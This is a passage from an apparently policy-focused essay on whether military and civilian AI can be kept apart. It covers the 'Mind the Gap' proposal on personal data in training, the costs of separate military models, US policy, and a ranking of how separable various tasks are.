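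| Reading data and requests | What the work is about | The check may reveal the navy project, along with other customers' secrets |

### Personal data and separate military models

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, propose using data to separate military from civilian AI. They think the debate about AI and weapons has focused on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. Armed forces already use AI to gather intelligence, watch people and find targets, and personal information helps with all three.

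Their argument has four main premises:

1. Personal information about civilians is useful for military surveillance and targeting.
2. Companies train commercial models on such information, which they collect from the web or buy from data brokers.
3. No reliable method keeps a finished model from exposing it, and outsiders can extract some of it through ordinary requests.
4. Limits on computing power or on the release of weights don't solve this problem.

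Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep personal data out of commercial models and to keep military systems separate from those models. Separation would also protect the military, because an enemy could plant misleading text on websites that developers use for training, and nobody can trace all the data and labour behind a commercial model. They therefore want governments to assess whether they could build military models without relying on commercial ones.

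The argument that commercial models can expose personal information is stronger than the argument that this gives armies much help. The paper's main examples of harm are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. They rely on personal data, but Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none is a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that the proposal concerns. An intelligence agency with recent phone records would probably learn little more about the same people from any personal data a chatbot retained from its training.

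Removing personal data from training would also not stop the model from analysing data that an agency supplied. Filtering had the same weakness in the biology experiment, where filtered models could still answer questions about text they were given. Surveillance may depend more on the general ability to search and connect records than on the names a model has memorised.

*Deep Ignorance*, published the following year, offers some hope on the third premise, because it suggests that developers can filter knowledge out before training even if they can't reliably remove it afterwards. Personal information would be much harder to filter out than a narrow branch of biology. It appears in news reports, court records, biographies and scientific papers, so a strict filter would remove a great deal of ordinary text.

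Separate military models would be expensive too. Training a model like DeepSeek's V3 takes millions of chip-hours, whereas adapting a small published one can take a few dozen. A military would still need a huge amount of general text to teach its model language, and would probably collect much of it from the same websites as civilian developers. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a separate model could still be inaccurate and leak its training data.

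The American government has since moved in the opposite direction. The Pentagon has made broad agreements with commercial developers, and a memorandum lets agencies adapt commercial and open models.

The proposal is more persuasive as a way to protect civilians' privacy and military security than as a way to deny AI to a foreign army. An army with its own model could still learn from civilian research and hire civilian engineers. Restricting the sale of personal data would be more direct, because an agency can't analyse records it doesn't have. A 2024 US executive order restricts some bulk sales to countries of concern, though Khlaaf and colleagues point out that it doesn't cover models trained on the data.

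### Which tasks are easiest to separate

Some tasks are easier than others for a developer to support for civilians without also supporting them for armed forces. Any ranking of tasks on this basis is partly a judgement, because most experiments on removing knowledge from models have concerned biology.

| Rank | Task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most separable) | Developing biological weapons | Much of the knowledge comes from a small body of specialist text that few civilians need |
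| 2 | Breaking into computer networks | Defenders need similar skills, but the provider of a hosted model can vet customers and look for attacks |
| 3 | Tracking particular people | Advertisers and police do similar work, but it depends on personal data whose sale governments can restrict |
| 4 | Recognising tanks or ships in images | The military can train an ordinary object detector on its own pictures |
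| 5 | Planning routes and supplies | A delivery company and an army solve much the same problem with different cargo |
| 6 (least separable) | Programming, translation and summarising documents | Nearly all customers want these skills, and an army can often use them without adapting the model |

Many of the PLA's published requests fall in the lower half of this ranking, including those for translation, document analysis and finding objects in images, though its classified work may differ. The ranking also doesn't measure how much harm each task could do. Keeping knowledge of biological weapons out of a public model might prevent a catastrophe while barely affecting an army's everyday use of AI.
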